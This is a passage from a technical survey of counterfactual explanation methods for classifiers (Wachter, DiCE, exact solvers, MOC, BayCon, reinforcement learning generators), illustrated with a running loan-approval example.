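Gradient descent treats every feature as continuous, so it can give race a meaningless value such as −1.0 or 0.4 when the only valid values are 0 and 1. Limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would still allow 0.4, so Wachter et al. ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. This is easy with one binary feature, but ten would require 1,024 runs.

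With race fixed, the unscaled distance led to impossible grades, such as a GPA of 8.4 for the white student in the table and −1.6 for another student. GPA covers a much smaller range than LSAT, so a change of several GPA points counts as small under an unscaled distance, even if the resulting GPA is impossible. Dividing by the standard deviation kept all five GPAs between 2.6 and 3.5. The L1 distance with MADs left every student's GPA unchanged, which kept the explanations short. The white student in the table would have had an average prediction with an LSAT score of 34.9, and the black student would have had one with a score of 33.5 and a different race.

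Whenever the researchers limited race to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white, and those for the three white students left race unchanged. The network's predictions for the black students therefore depended on their race. The results under the unscaled distance also suggested this dependence. To lower the above-average predictions of two white students, the search moved their race towards black, to the meaningless values of 0.3 and 0.9. But someone who saw only the final explanations for the white students would have seen no sign of the bias. Wachter and colleagues add that a dependence on race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because it may be legally justified.

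They also trained a similar network to predict diabetes risk among Pima women from eight features, and looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. This time they kept every feature within its range in the training data. With the L1 distance, two of the three explanations they printed changed only the insulin level two hours after a test, and the third changed insulin and blood glucose. These explanations are easy to read, but a patient cannot directly choose her insulin level.

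### DiCE: searching for several counterfactuals together

Random restarts give varied counterfactuals only if they happen to end in different places. DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, makes variety part of the objective. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for k counterfactuals at once by minimising

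(1/k) Σ yloss(f(x′ᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(x′ᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first sum penalises counterfactuals that do not get the desired class, and the second penalises distance from the original case. The last term rewards differences between the counterfactuals. After trying various weights, the researchers fixed λ₁ at 0.5 and λ₂ at 1 for every case, instead of raising a weight during the search, as Wachter's method does.

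DiCE uses a hinge loss for the class penalty. For an approval, this is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. The penalty shrinks as the score rises and is zero for scores of 1 or more. A squared penalty with a target probability of 1 would keep falling as the score rose well beyond the decision boundary, which would lead to larger changes than the person needs.

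In the loan case, suppose the bank converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic formula, so that a score of 0 means 50%. Wachter's method with a target score of 0 leads to an income of £52,000. DiCE's hinge loss reaches zero at a score of 1, or a probability of 73%, which takes an income of £72,000. By default, Seldon's program requires a probability within 0.05 of 1, which takes an income of about £111,000. The bank would approve all three, but only the £52,000 figure shows the applicant how far their income fell short. DiCE's extra margin gives some protection if the bank's model shifts slightly, but it requires the applicant to earn another £20,000.

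The diversity term is the determinant of a table K, whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + dist(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)). For two counterfactuals at distance d, K has ones on its diagonal and 1/(1 + d) in the other two places, so the determinant is

1 − 1/(1 + d)²

The determinant is 0 for two identical counterfactuals, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and 0.94 at a distance of 3. Separating two near-duplicates therefore raises it a lot, but moving them further apart adds little once they are already far apart. With more than two counterfactuals, a single identical pair makes the determinant 0.

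If we leave out the hinge loss's extra margin, the refused applicant could have the following three varied options. The distance is DiCE's, the mean of the MAD-scaled changes over the features.

| Option | Income | Debt | Years in job | Distance from the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn £22,000 more | 52 | 8 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Stay 5.5 years longer | 30 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.92 |
| Clear the debt and earn £6,000 more | 36 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |

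All three applications score exactly 0. The determinant for this set is about 0.65, compared with 0.004 for three incomes of 52, 53 and 54. The varied set is slightly further from the original application, which adds 0.04 to the objective, but its diversity lowers the objective by 0.64. An applicant with savings might find the third option by far the easiest, but a search for only the closest counterfactual would not have returned it.

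The objective does not count how many features change, because that count changes in whole-number steps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. DiCE instead improves sparsity after the search by restoring numerical features that changed only a little to their original values, one at a time, as long as the counterfactual keeps its class. If the search returned an income of 55, a debt of 7.8 and 1.1 years in the job, DiCE could restore the debt to 8 and the years to 1, because an income of 55 is enough by itself.

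Users can also restrict the search by setting a permitted range for a feature or by listing the features that may change. An applicant who cannot wait could leave years in the job off that list. Such limits are easy to add to gradient descent. As *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) notes, the program can keep a feature fixed simply by ignoring its gradient.

### How DiCE performed

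Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on Adult-Income, LendingClub, German-Credit and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend within two years. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer on each dataset and requested up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 cases. They compared DiCE with several methods, including Wachter's search with random restarts and DiCE's objective without the diversity term.

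Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, however many the researchers requested. The other methods did well when asked for one, but returned more duplicates and failures as the number grew. On COMPAS, which has only one numerical feature, none of these other methods found more than six distinct counterfactuals for any case. Random restarts are therefore an unreliable source of variety. On LendingClub, DiCE's sets of ten varied up to eleven times as much in their numerical features as those of the other methods. This is expected, since DiCE rewards variety, but the added variety also put its counterfactuals further from the original cases.

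The individual results were less convincing as advice. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one counterfactual reached a predicted income above $50,000 by changing her into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. For a black defendant in COMPAS, one counterfactual changed only her race, which she cannot act on. On Adult-Income, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. The researchers filtered out such cases after the search, but noted that building the constraint into the search would be more efficient.

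They also compared DiCE with LIME, the attribution method that fits a linear formula around one case. They tested how well each explanation would let someone predict the model's decisions on similar cases. In place of a person, they used a simple rule for DiCE that gives each new case the class of its nearest neighbor among the original case and its counterfactuals. For LIME, they used its linear formula. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the cases in the desired class and wrongly includes few others.

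On Adult-Income, with four counterfactuals and test cases very close to the original, DiCE scored 0.44 and LIME 0.19. DiCE also did better in most other settings, although it used at most ten counterfactuals and LIME used 5,000 samples. The main exception was LendingClub with ten counterfactuals, where DiCE missed many cases in the desired class. However, counterfactuals from random restarts and from the objective without diversity did about as well as DiCE's on every dataset except LendingClub, so the advantage over LIME came mostly from using counterfactuals at all. A score of 0.44 is far from perfect, and a nearest-example rule may be a poor model of how people reason.

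Later tests disagree about how reliably DiCE finds valid counterfactuals. *DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) reran DiCE on the same four datasets with different models and software, and reported validity between 18% and 89%. The paper's own version of DiCE, which adds a term meant to keep counterfactuals stable under small disturbances, had higher validity in ten of twelve combinations of dataset and software. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues, 2026) found that all 18,871 counterfactuals DiCE produced for a model of US flight delays were valid. The models differed too much between these studies to isolate a cause, but a user should check each counterfactual before relying on it.

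The flight study also found that DiCE's counterfactuals often included changes too small to mean anything to the reader, a problem that validity does not measure. Bensalem and colleagues described each numerical feature in everyday categories, such as low, medium and high, and counted a change as perceptible only if it altered the description. Every change was perceptible in only 31% of DiCE's counterfactuals. Half of the counterfactuals changed five or more of the 13 features. When the researchers measured distance in terms of the descriptions instead, every change became perceptible, but the median number of changed features was still five.

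### Where gradient search fails

Even on a smooth model, the objective can be hard to minimise. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), by Wachter's co-author Chris Russell, points out that a large λ creates a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. A step that is slightly too long crosses the valley and climbs the other side, while progress along the floor is slow. The L1 distance is also difficult to minimise because its slope changes abruptly where a feature equals its original value, which is where a sparse solution lies. The search can step back and forth across that point and finish with a debt of 7.98 instead of 8. DiCE's restoration step corrects many of these small errors, but it cannot fix a search that has settled in the wrong local minimum.

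DiCE has no general way to avoid local minima either. Its original version started from random points and ran for up to 5,000 steps, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledged that it might not always find a valid counterfactual. The current code, hosted by the InterpretML project, starts near the original case by default.

Categorical features, such as occupation or housing status, are hard to search with gradients because they have no intermediate values. DiCE gives each category its own number between 0 and 1, adds a penalty that pushes the numbers for each feature to sum to 1, and selects the category with the largest number at the end. During the search, an applicant can therefore be 0.6 homeowner and 0.4 tenant. Rounding this to "homeowner" changes the input, so the model may assign it a different class.

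Distance is just as hard to define for categorical features. DiCE counts any change of category as 1, so moving from a high-school education to a doctorate adds the same distance as moving to a bachelor's degree. Dividing by the MAD does not solve this, because the MAD requires numerical values. Even for a feature coded as 0 or 1, the MAD is zero whenever more than half the people share a value, so the division is undefined.

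The most serious limitation is that many models have no useful gradient. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of thresholds, such as "income at least 52", and gives the same output to every case that passes the same tests. Raising an income from 30 to 31 then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. Random forests and other methods that combine many trees have the same problem. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVER*, observe that practical systems for tabular data commonly use tree-based models and rule-based data preparation, which make gradient methods unreliable or impossible to use.

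A program can estimate a gradient without seeing inside the model by shifting each feature slightly and recording the change in output. Seldon's software offers this for black-box models. It works if the output varies smoothly, but on a tree the shift has to be large enough to cross a threshold. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) applied this kind of search to a random forest and obtained counterfactuals that changed about 62 features on average. It attributes this to Wachter's method having no sparsity constraint. But the study used a squared distance, which spreads changes over many features even in the three-feature loan model, so the result is weak evidence about the L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended.

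Mothilal and colleagues named the need for gradients as a limitation of their original method. The DiCE software now also includes methods that work with any black-box model. According to InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE*, these methods sample points near the original case instead of following a gradient.

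## Searching without gradients: exact solvers, evolution and Bayesian optimisation

A gradient search may return nothing because no counterfactual exists or because the search missed it. Exact solvers can determine which, and they also work on decision trees, where the gradient is zero, but they need a full description of the model. Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation need only the model's outputs, but they prove nothing about the cases they did not try.

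### An integer program for linear models

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat the search in a linear model as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each feature j that the person can change has a list of permitted changes aⱼₖ, and each change has a cost cⱼₖ. A switch vⱼₖ is 1 if the program selects that change and 0 if it does not. The program solves

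min Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ  subject to  Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ aⱼₖ vⱼₖ ≥ −f(x)

with at most one switch on for each feature. Here wⱼ is the model's weight for the feature and f(x) is the person's current score, so the changes must gain at least as many points as the person is short. Features that the person cannot change have no switches. Extra conditions can rule out impossible combinations, such as being both married and single.

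Suppose the refused applicant needs 1.1 more points and, within two years, could raise their income by £5,000, £10,000 or £15,000, cut their debt by £4,000 or £8,000, and add one or two years in the job. For audits, Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population and count only the largest shift in any one feature. If £5,000 of income is worth 10 percentiles, £4,000 of debt 20, and a year in the job 10, the lowest possible cost is 20. One way to achieve it is an income of £40,000, a debt of £4,000 and two years in the job, which scores exactly 0. A lower cost would allow at most £5,000 more income and one more year in the job, which together gain only 0.45 points.

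A computer can try all 36 combinations here, but 16 features with 20 permitted changes each would give more than 10²¹. Solvers avoid trying most combinations by using branch and bound. They fix some of the switches, calculate the best result the others could still achieve, and discard the whole branch if that is not good enough. For example, if income stays at 30 and debt falls by 4, the applicant gains 0.4 points and can gain at most another 0.4 from years in the job. The total of 0.8 is below 1.1, so the solver skips every combination in that branch. In the experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

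If the solver discards every branch, it has proved that no permitted change would bring approval. This would happen if the applicant could not get a pay rise and could pay off only £4,000. The proof covers only the permitted changes, so Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits on features such as income.

They used the program to audit whole populations. On records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained nine logistic regressions with different strengths of a penalty that removes features from the model. The penalty barely affected accuracy but greatly affected recourse. Everyone refused under weak penalties could act to reverse the decision, but under strong penalties some people could not, and the median change the rest needed rose from 20 percentiles to 39. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. A lender could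 avoid the problem by recording only recent defaults.

In another audit, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then needed a shift of at least 66 percentiles in some feature, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

An exact solution can still be poor advice. One list of changes for a 28-year-old included being 60 to 89 days late with a payment once instead of never. The solver guarantees only that the model would approve the altered case, not that the change is sensible.

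### Turning the model into logic

Neural networks and forests do not meet the linear condition. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) handle them with software verification tools that determine whether any values can make a logical formula true. Their method, MACE, combines three requirements in one formula: the model gives the desired result, the altered case lies within a distance δ of the original, and every change is permitted.

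Suppose the bank replaced its scoring formula with a decision tree that approves a case if

(income ≥ 52) or (debt ≤ 4 and years in job ≥ 3)

The distance is the average change across the three features, with each change divided by the feature's range. If the ranges are 100 for income, 40 for debt and 20 for years in the job, an income of 52 is at a distance of (22/100)/3 = 0.073, while a debt of 4 with three years in the job is slightly closer, at (4/40 + 2/20)/3 = 0.067.

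MACE finds the closest counterfactual by repeatedly halving an interval. The solver finds a counterfactual within a distance of 0.5, then within 0.25 and 0.125, but proves that none exists within 0.0625. The smallest distance therefore lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, and the next test is at the midpoint. Ten tests narrow the interval to about 0.001, which is enough here to pick out the debt of 4 and the three years. The solver works with the thresholds themselves, so it is unaffected by the flat output that makes gradient descent fail. The same method works for a neural network if each unit outputs either its input or zero, since this can also be written as an either-or statement.

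The method is "model-agnostic" in that one procedure covers many kinds of model, but it needs the model's rules or weights to write the formula, so it does not work on a black box.

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 unfavourable decisions from each of the Adult, Credit and COMPAS datasets. MACE found a plausible counterfactual every time, as its design guarantees. "Plausible" meant only that each feature had a valid type and a value within the observed range. On average, its counterfactuals were 70% closer than those of competing methods on Adult, 75% closer on Credit and 21% closer on COMPAS. One competing method returned the nearest person in the data who had received the other decision.

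MACE's disadvantage was its running time. It took less than five seconds for logistic regression, roughly 5 to 60 seconds for trees and forests, and between a minute and three hours for a neural network with just two hidden layers of ten units. The competitors never took more than 30 seconds, but only the lookup in the data could handle the neural network.

The exact distances also exposed a fault in one model, a random forest trained on the Adult dataset that relied heavily on age. About a fifth of the closest counterfactuals changed the person's age, and keeping age fixed for these people doubled the distance to the closest counterfactual on average.

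### Exact search in tree ensembles

A forest of 100 trees, each five levels deep, has up to 3,200 leaves, and a counterfactual must end in one leaf of every tree. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, wrote the search for a counterfactual as an integer program called OCEAN. Its binary variables record whether the altered case goes left or right at each level of each tree. Other conditions keep the trees consistent, so that income cannot be below 40 in one tree and above 50 in another. A final condition requires the combined vote to favour the desired class. OCEAN needs far fewer binary variables than earlier programs, which used one for every leaf and every possible feature level.

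For forests of this size, OCEAN's average time to find the closest counterfactual ranged from about half a second to three seconds across eight datasets. MACE exceeded the 15-minute limit on four of them. The comparison also included feature tweaking, a heuristic, meaning a method that usually finds a decent answer quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. It was no faster than OCEAN on most datasets, and its counterfactuals were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far away as the closest ones. On two datasets it found none.

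Errors of this size could make an applicant give up, for example if they need another £2,000 and a heuristic suggests £20,000. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, add that the errors can be uneven, so one applicant gets nearly the easiest route while another gets a far harder one than necessary.

Their own solver, CPCF, uses the fact that a tree ensemble's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. If the trees split income only at 40 and 52, the model treats incomes of 41 and 51 identically. CPCF can therefore choose among intervals instead of exact amounts and still give an exact result. On ten datasets, its median time for a forest whose trees contribute graded scores was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, including setup, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Where each tree casts a single yes-or-no vote, a solver based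 purely on true-or-false statements did best. CPCF and OCEAN can also stop early and return the best counterfactual found so far, with a limit on how much closer any other could be.

Exact search is now fast enough on ordinary tree ensembles that speed is no longer a good reason to use a heuristic instead. But the counterfactual it finds is optimal only for the chosen distance, and changing how that distance scales the features can change the result.

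### Proving that nothing would work

An exact search can also show that a person has no way to change the decision. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, call this a fixed prediction and test for it separately from the search for advice. For each person, they use an integer program to list every combination of feature values the person could reach, called the reachable set, and run the model on all of them. If the model rejects every combination, the prediction is fixed. The method works on black-box models because the integer program builds the list from rules about how people's features can change, without using the model, so the same list can be used to check any number of models.

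Such lists grow quickly. The method keeps them manageable by splitting the features into groups that can change independently, listing the options for each group and combining them. It requires features with a finite number of values, so amounts such as income must be divided into bands.

An accurate model can leave people with no way to reverse a refusal. Suppose a lender knows only whether each of 150 people has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both facts can change from no to yes but never back. With the most accurate classifier, the lender refuses the 42 people for whom both are true, 15 of whom would have repaid. None of them can change either fact, so they will be refused for as long as the lender keeps the model.

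The table shows how often this happened on three real credit datasets. The figures are shares of the people each model refused.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost (trees trained in sequence) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

Cheon and colleagues' figure of 59% for HELOC covered changes to one feature at a time. Kothari and colleagues allowed any combination of changes, and more than a fifth of people still had no route. The rules on what could change again included only indisputable limits, so the real shares are probably higher.

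No type of model was consistently safer. The random forest left the most people without recourse on two datasets and almost nobody on the third. On HELOC, it was about as accurate as XGBoost, so a lender could have reduced the share of applicants without recourse by nine percentage points by choosing XGBoost instead.

Methods not built for this test gave misleading answers. For the XGBoost model on HELOC, DiCE returned no counterfactual for 42.7% of refused applicants, although about half of them did have a route to approval. For another 42.1%, it suggested changes that broke the rules. The software from Ustun and colleagues could not enforce rules that link features, such as the rule that applicants get older as their account history gets longer, so it made impossible suggestions to 41.1% of those refused by the HELOC logistic regression. When the researchers checked only simple rules, about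 99% of these applicants appeared to have recourse.

Checking whether known people have recourse can miss future applicants who have none. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead search for regions in which nobody has recourse. They cite a model for allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom that excluded all young patients, however ill. Their method covers linear classifiers and describes each region as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature.

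The proof for a box rests on Farkas' lemma, which says that either some values satisfy a set of linear inequalities, or adding the inequalities in suitable proportions produces a contradiction. Suppose nobody in the loan example can get a pay rise, pay off more than £4,000 or add more than two years in the job. Debt and years can then contribute at most 0.4 points each, so the total gain is at most 0.8. Everyone with an income of 30 or less, a debt of at least 8 and no more than one year in the job needs at least 1.1 points. Recourse would require a gain that meets both limits, which is impossible, so nobody in the box has recourse, including people who have never applied. An auditor can run this check without customer data, and Lawless and colleagues report that it takes seconds on real problems.

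### Evolving a set of candidates

If the bank reveals only its decisions, an exact solver cannot search inside the model. An evolutionary algorithm can still search by keeping a population of candidates, running the model on each, and building new candidates from the better ones.

Dandl, Molnar, Binder and Bischl applied this idea in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (MOC, 2020). The method minimises four quantities: the gap between the model's output and the desired output, the distance from the original case, the number of changed features, and the distance from real cases in the data. Both distances are Gower distances, which average the differences across features. A numeric difference is divided by the feature's range, as in the MACE example, and a change of category counts as 1.

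Wachter's method and DiCE combine their aims in a weighted sum, so someone has to choose the weights. MOC keeps the four quantities separate and returns a Pareto set, which contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four quantities and better on at least one. The table applies this to the original loan formula, assuming the nearest past applicants had the values (40, 2, 1) and (55, 10, 3) for income, debt and years.

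| Change | Points short of approval | Distance from the application | Features changed | Distance from nearest past applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 52 | 0 | 0.073 | 1 | 0.060 |
| Income 40 and debt 2 | 0 | 0.083 | 2 | 0 |
| Income 45 | 0.35 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.067 |
| 6.5 years in job | 0 | 0.092 | 1 | 0.158 |

The income of 52 dominates the 6.5 years in the job. None of the remaining three options dominates another. The combination of 40 and 2 changes more features but matches a real past applicant, and the income of 45 is the closest, although the bank would still refuse it. A Pareto set can therefore include options that fall just short of changing the decision, and someone has to remove these before giving the results to an applicant.

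MOC searches with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm that also drives ACTER, a later method for explaining reinforcement learning agents. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the model on every candidate and calculate the four quantities.
2. Sort the candidates into layers. The first layer contains those that nothing dominates, the second those that only the first layer dominates, and so on.
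3. Choose parents, preferring earlier layers and, within a layer, candidates with few similar neighbours.
4. Mix the parents' values and alter some at random. Mixing (52, 8, 1) with (40, 2, 1) could give (52, 2, 1), and a random change could then lower the income to 46.
5. Pool parents and offspring, keep the best by the same two criteria, and start again.

Preferring isolated candidates maintains variety, much as the diversity term does in DiCE. The loop does not require a smooth model or numerical features. However, it does not show how far the final set is from the best possible one, and a second run with a different random seed can give different results.

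Evolutionary search also has to run the model a great many times. GeCo (Schleich et al., 2021) is a genetic algorithm designed to return counterfactuals in real time (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026, *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*). It saves work by storing only each candidate's changes and simplifying the model in advance for the features that stay fixed.

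### BayCon: learning where to look

Bayesian optimisation economises differently. It learns from the candidates tried so far and uses a cheap prediction to decide which to try next. Romashov, Gjoreski and colleagues (2022) built *BayCon* on this principle. It rates every candidate with a single score between 0 and 1, where higher is better:

F = S_f · S_x · S_y

S_f is the share of features that stay the same. S_x is 1 minus the Gower distance from the original case. S_y measures how closely the candidate's output matches the desired output. For a classifier, it is 1 if the candidate gets the desired class and 0 otherwise. The table uses the same assumed ranges as before: 100 for income, 40 for debt and 20 for years in the job.

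| Change | S_f | S_x | S_y | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 52 | 2/3 | 0.927 | 1 | 0.618 |
| Income 40 and debt 2 | 1/3 | 0.917 | 1 | 0.306 |
| Income 80 | 2/3 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.556 |
| Income 40, debt 4 and 2 years in job | 0 | 0.917 | 1 | 0 |
| Income 51 | 2/3 | 0.930 | 0 | 0 |

The income of 52 scores about twice as high as the combination of 40 and 2, almost entirely because it changes one feature instead of two. With so few features, S_f outweighs distance so much that even an income of 80 scores higher than the combination. The integer program's solution, in the fourth row, scores zero because it changes every feature, even though the bank would approve it. The effect is much weaker in a dataset with 40 features, where changing a second feature lowers S_f only from 0.975 to 0.95.

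The last row shows a more serious problem. An income of 51 is £1,000 short of approval, but it scores zero, just like an income of 31. If S_y is yes-or-no, every candidate short of the target scores zero, so S_y does not rise as the search gets closer. For models that predict a number, BayCon uses a graded S_y. If a model predicts 3,141 bicycle rentals and the user wants between 4,500 and 5,000, S_y rises as the prediction approaches 4,500. Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues later devised graded scores for clusters for the same reason in *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* (2024).

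BayCon first samples candidates around the original case. It favours small changes, with each extra altered feature half as likely as the one before, and divides each numerical range into 100 steps so that candidates do not differ by trivial amounts. It then runs the model on these candidates, calculates F for each, and trains a random forest to predict F from how far each feature moved, how many features moved, and the Gower distance. This forest is the surrogate, which estimates F with less computation than running the model. The spread of its trees' predictions measures the uncertainty of each estimate.

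New candidates come partly from the neighbourhood of the best ones so far and partly from random sampling across the full ranges. BayCon ranks them by expected improvement:

EI = (μ − F* − ξ) Φ(Z) + σ φ(Z),  with  Z = (μ − F* − ξ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the trees' predictions, F* is the best score so far, and ξ is a constant set to 0.01. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. If σ is 0, EI is 0.

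Suppose the best score so far is 0.60. One candidate has a predicted score of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives an expected improvement of 0.011. Another has a lower predicted score of 0.58 but a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives an expected improvement of 0.027. BayCon ranks the second higher because it is more likely to beat the best score by a large margin. It then runs the real model on the highest-ranked candidates, adds the results to the surrogate's training data and repeats.

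For a classifier, the yes-or-no S_y weakens this process at the start. Until BayCon finds its first valid counterfactual, every F is zero, so every tree in the surrogate predicts zero, there is no uncertainty, and the expected improvement is the same everywhere. The search is therefore random up to that point. It helps that the first samples lie near the original case and that the search continues for up to 100 rounds if it has found nothing.

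Finally, a local outlier factor filter removes any counterfactual that lies in a much sparser region than its nearest neighbours in the training data. This requires access to that data but not to the model's internals.

Romashov and colleagues compared BayCon with MOC using random forests and support vector machines on three classification and three regression datasets, with 8 to 125 features. BayCon took 23 seconds per run on average, and MOC took 210. On data about 21,613 house sales, BayCon took 26 seconds, while MOC did not finish within 15 minutes. BayCon's counterfactuals were also closer to the original inputs and changed fewer features in almost every comparison. For the random forest that predicted diabetes, they changed about 1.3 of the eight features on average, compared with 2.4 for MOC.

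MOC was better at reaching the target in two of the regression tests, both of which used support vector machines. Its average S_y was a perfect 1 in both, while BayCon averaged 0.72 on bicycle rentals and 0.67 on Tecator, the dataset with 125 features. Some of BayCon's results in these tests fell outside the range the user wanted, so their advantage in distance matters little.

The comparison also favoured BayCon in two ways. The researchers scored both methods on the three parts of the score that BayCon maximises, whereas MOC also optimises for closeness to real data. They also compared equal numbers of counterfactuals from each method, although BayCon returned 8,363 per run on average and MOC returned 47. This often meant comparing BayCon's best few dozen out of thousands with everything MOC had found. The difference in speed is large enough to be convincing, but the difference in quality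 is less certain. No applicant could use thousands of counterfactuals, and Romashov and colleagues left how to select among them to future work.

### Reinforcement learning as a search tool

The methods described so far run a new search for every applicant. A reinforcement learning agent can instead train on many past cases and learn a policy for altering them, so that a new case needs only a few steps. Researchers call this amortisation, because the heavy computation is done once, during training, and shared across all later explanations.

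Saleem and colleagues treat the task as a sequence of small edits. The state is the case's current feature values and the class the model gives it. Each action raises or lowers one feature by a fixed step, and features that cannot change have no actions. The episode ends when the class switches or the agent runs out of steps. A switch earns a reward of 10, minus penalties for the number of changed features and for the distance from the original. Running out of steps brings a penalty of 1. For the refused applicant, the agent might raise income £1,000 at a time until the bank approves at £52,000. With steps of £5,000, it would overshoot to £55,000.

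The agent is rewarded for validity only at the end, so it starts with as little guidance as BayCon, but it learns from many cases which edits tend to lead to approval. For earlier agents, the state contained only the feature values. Adding the current class made training faster and produced significantly more valid counterfactuals across seven datasets. The distance penalty is less well chosen, because it uses cosine distance, which compares only the proportions between features and so counts doubling every scaled value as no change.

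A method by Samoilescu and colleagues (2021) produces batches of counterfactuals in a single pass. SAC-FACT (2023) trains a new agent for every case, so it loses the efficiency of reusing a policy. A trained policy is also not guaranteed to find a counterfactual, so an applicant may still have a route to approval when the policy runs out of steps.

These methods all use an agent as part of the generator, but they explain the classifier. The agent's actions are edits to a loan application, and the explanation doesn't need to cover why it raised the income before the debt. Explaining a reinforcement learning agent is a different problem, because the explanation must cover the agent's own actions, such as why a driving agent braked.

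## Keeping counterfactuals realistic, and how the generators compare

The closest counterfactual for the refused applicant is an income of £52,000 after one year in the job, but the bank may never have seen such a person. Suppose that approved applicants earn £55,000 on average (standard deviation £10,000) and have been in their jobs for an average of seven years (standard deviation three), with a correlation of 0.8 between income and time in the job. If both follow bell curves, approved applicants who earn £52,000 have been in the job for about six years on average, and fewer than one in 500 of them have been there for a year or less.

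The same happens with house prices, an example from *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019). Adding bedrooms without adding floor area can push a model's valuation above £500,000, but the altered house doesn't resemble houses that are really worth that much.

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways unrealistic counterfactuals can harm people. The goal may be out of reach, as when a lender tells a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary. If the applicant does reach it, the model bases its approval on very little data, so they may get a loan they fail to repay.

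### The same search as an adversarial example

Wachter and colleagues called adversarial examples counterfactuals under another name. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the same objective, a distance plus a penalty for missing the desired output, can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* proves that, for models that are approximately linear near the case, Wachter's search with a squared distance and suitable settings returns the same point as two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

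Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues pointed to the choice of distance and to the unrealistic inputs that adversarial attacks often produce. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat the two as formally equivalent and argue that they differ in what their features mean. An applicant can understand a change in income, but people can learn little from a list of 200 slightly altered pixel values.

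Freiesleben objects that attacks also work on meaningful features. An applicant might get a loan by falsely reporting two extra pets, if the model responds to pets and the bank never checks. He argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that was always right would still have counterfactuals, such as the nearest 9 to a handwritten 3, but no adversarial examples. He adds, as a smaller difference, that an attack can still succeed if it is slightly further from the original input than necessary, but a counterfactual that isn't the closest may include changes that played no part in the decision.

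This also explains why the same search tends to give explanations for loan models and attacks for image classifiers. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest point that the model labels differently is therefore likely to be unlike the training data, and the model is unreliable on such points.

Freiesleben's definition is convincing but hard to apply. If the model approves someone with an income of 52 and one year in the job, whether it is wrong depends on whether that person would repay. The bank can't check this because it has no such person in its records. In practice, a generator can only check how well real cases support the counterfactual.

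### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) proposed one such check. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket that the model assigns to the desired class without any real example there to support it. For instance, a random forest might approve incomes between 33 and 34 because of how its thresholds happen to overlap.

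To find these pockets, the researchers sampled many points around each test case, as far out as the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. They linked nearby sampled points of that class into groups, then widened the area until each group reached a real example or stopped growing. They also ran three generators on the high-risk cases, where at least a quarter of the sampled points of the other class were unjustified.

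| Data and model | Test cases with an unjustified pocket nearby | Justified counterfactuals in high-risk cases (range over three generators) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
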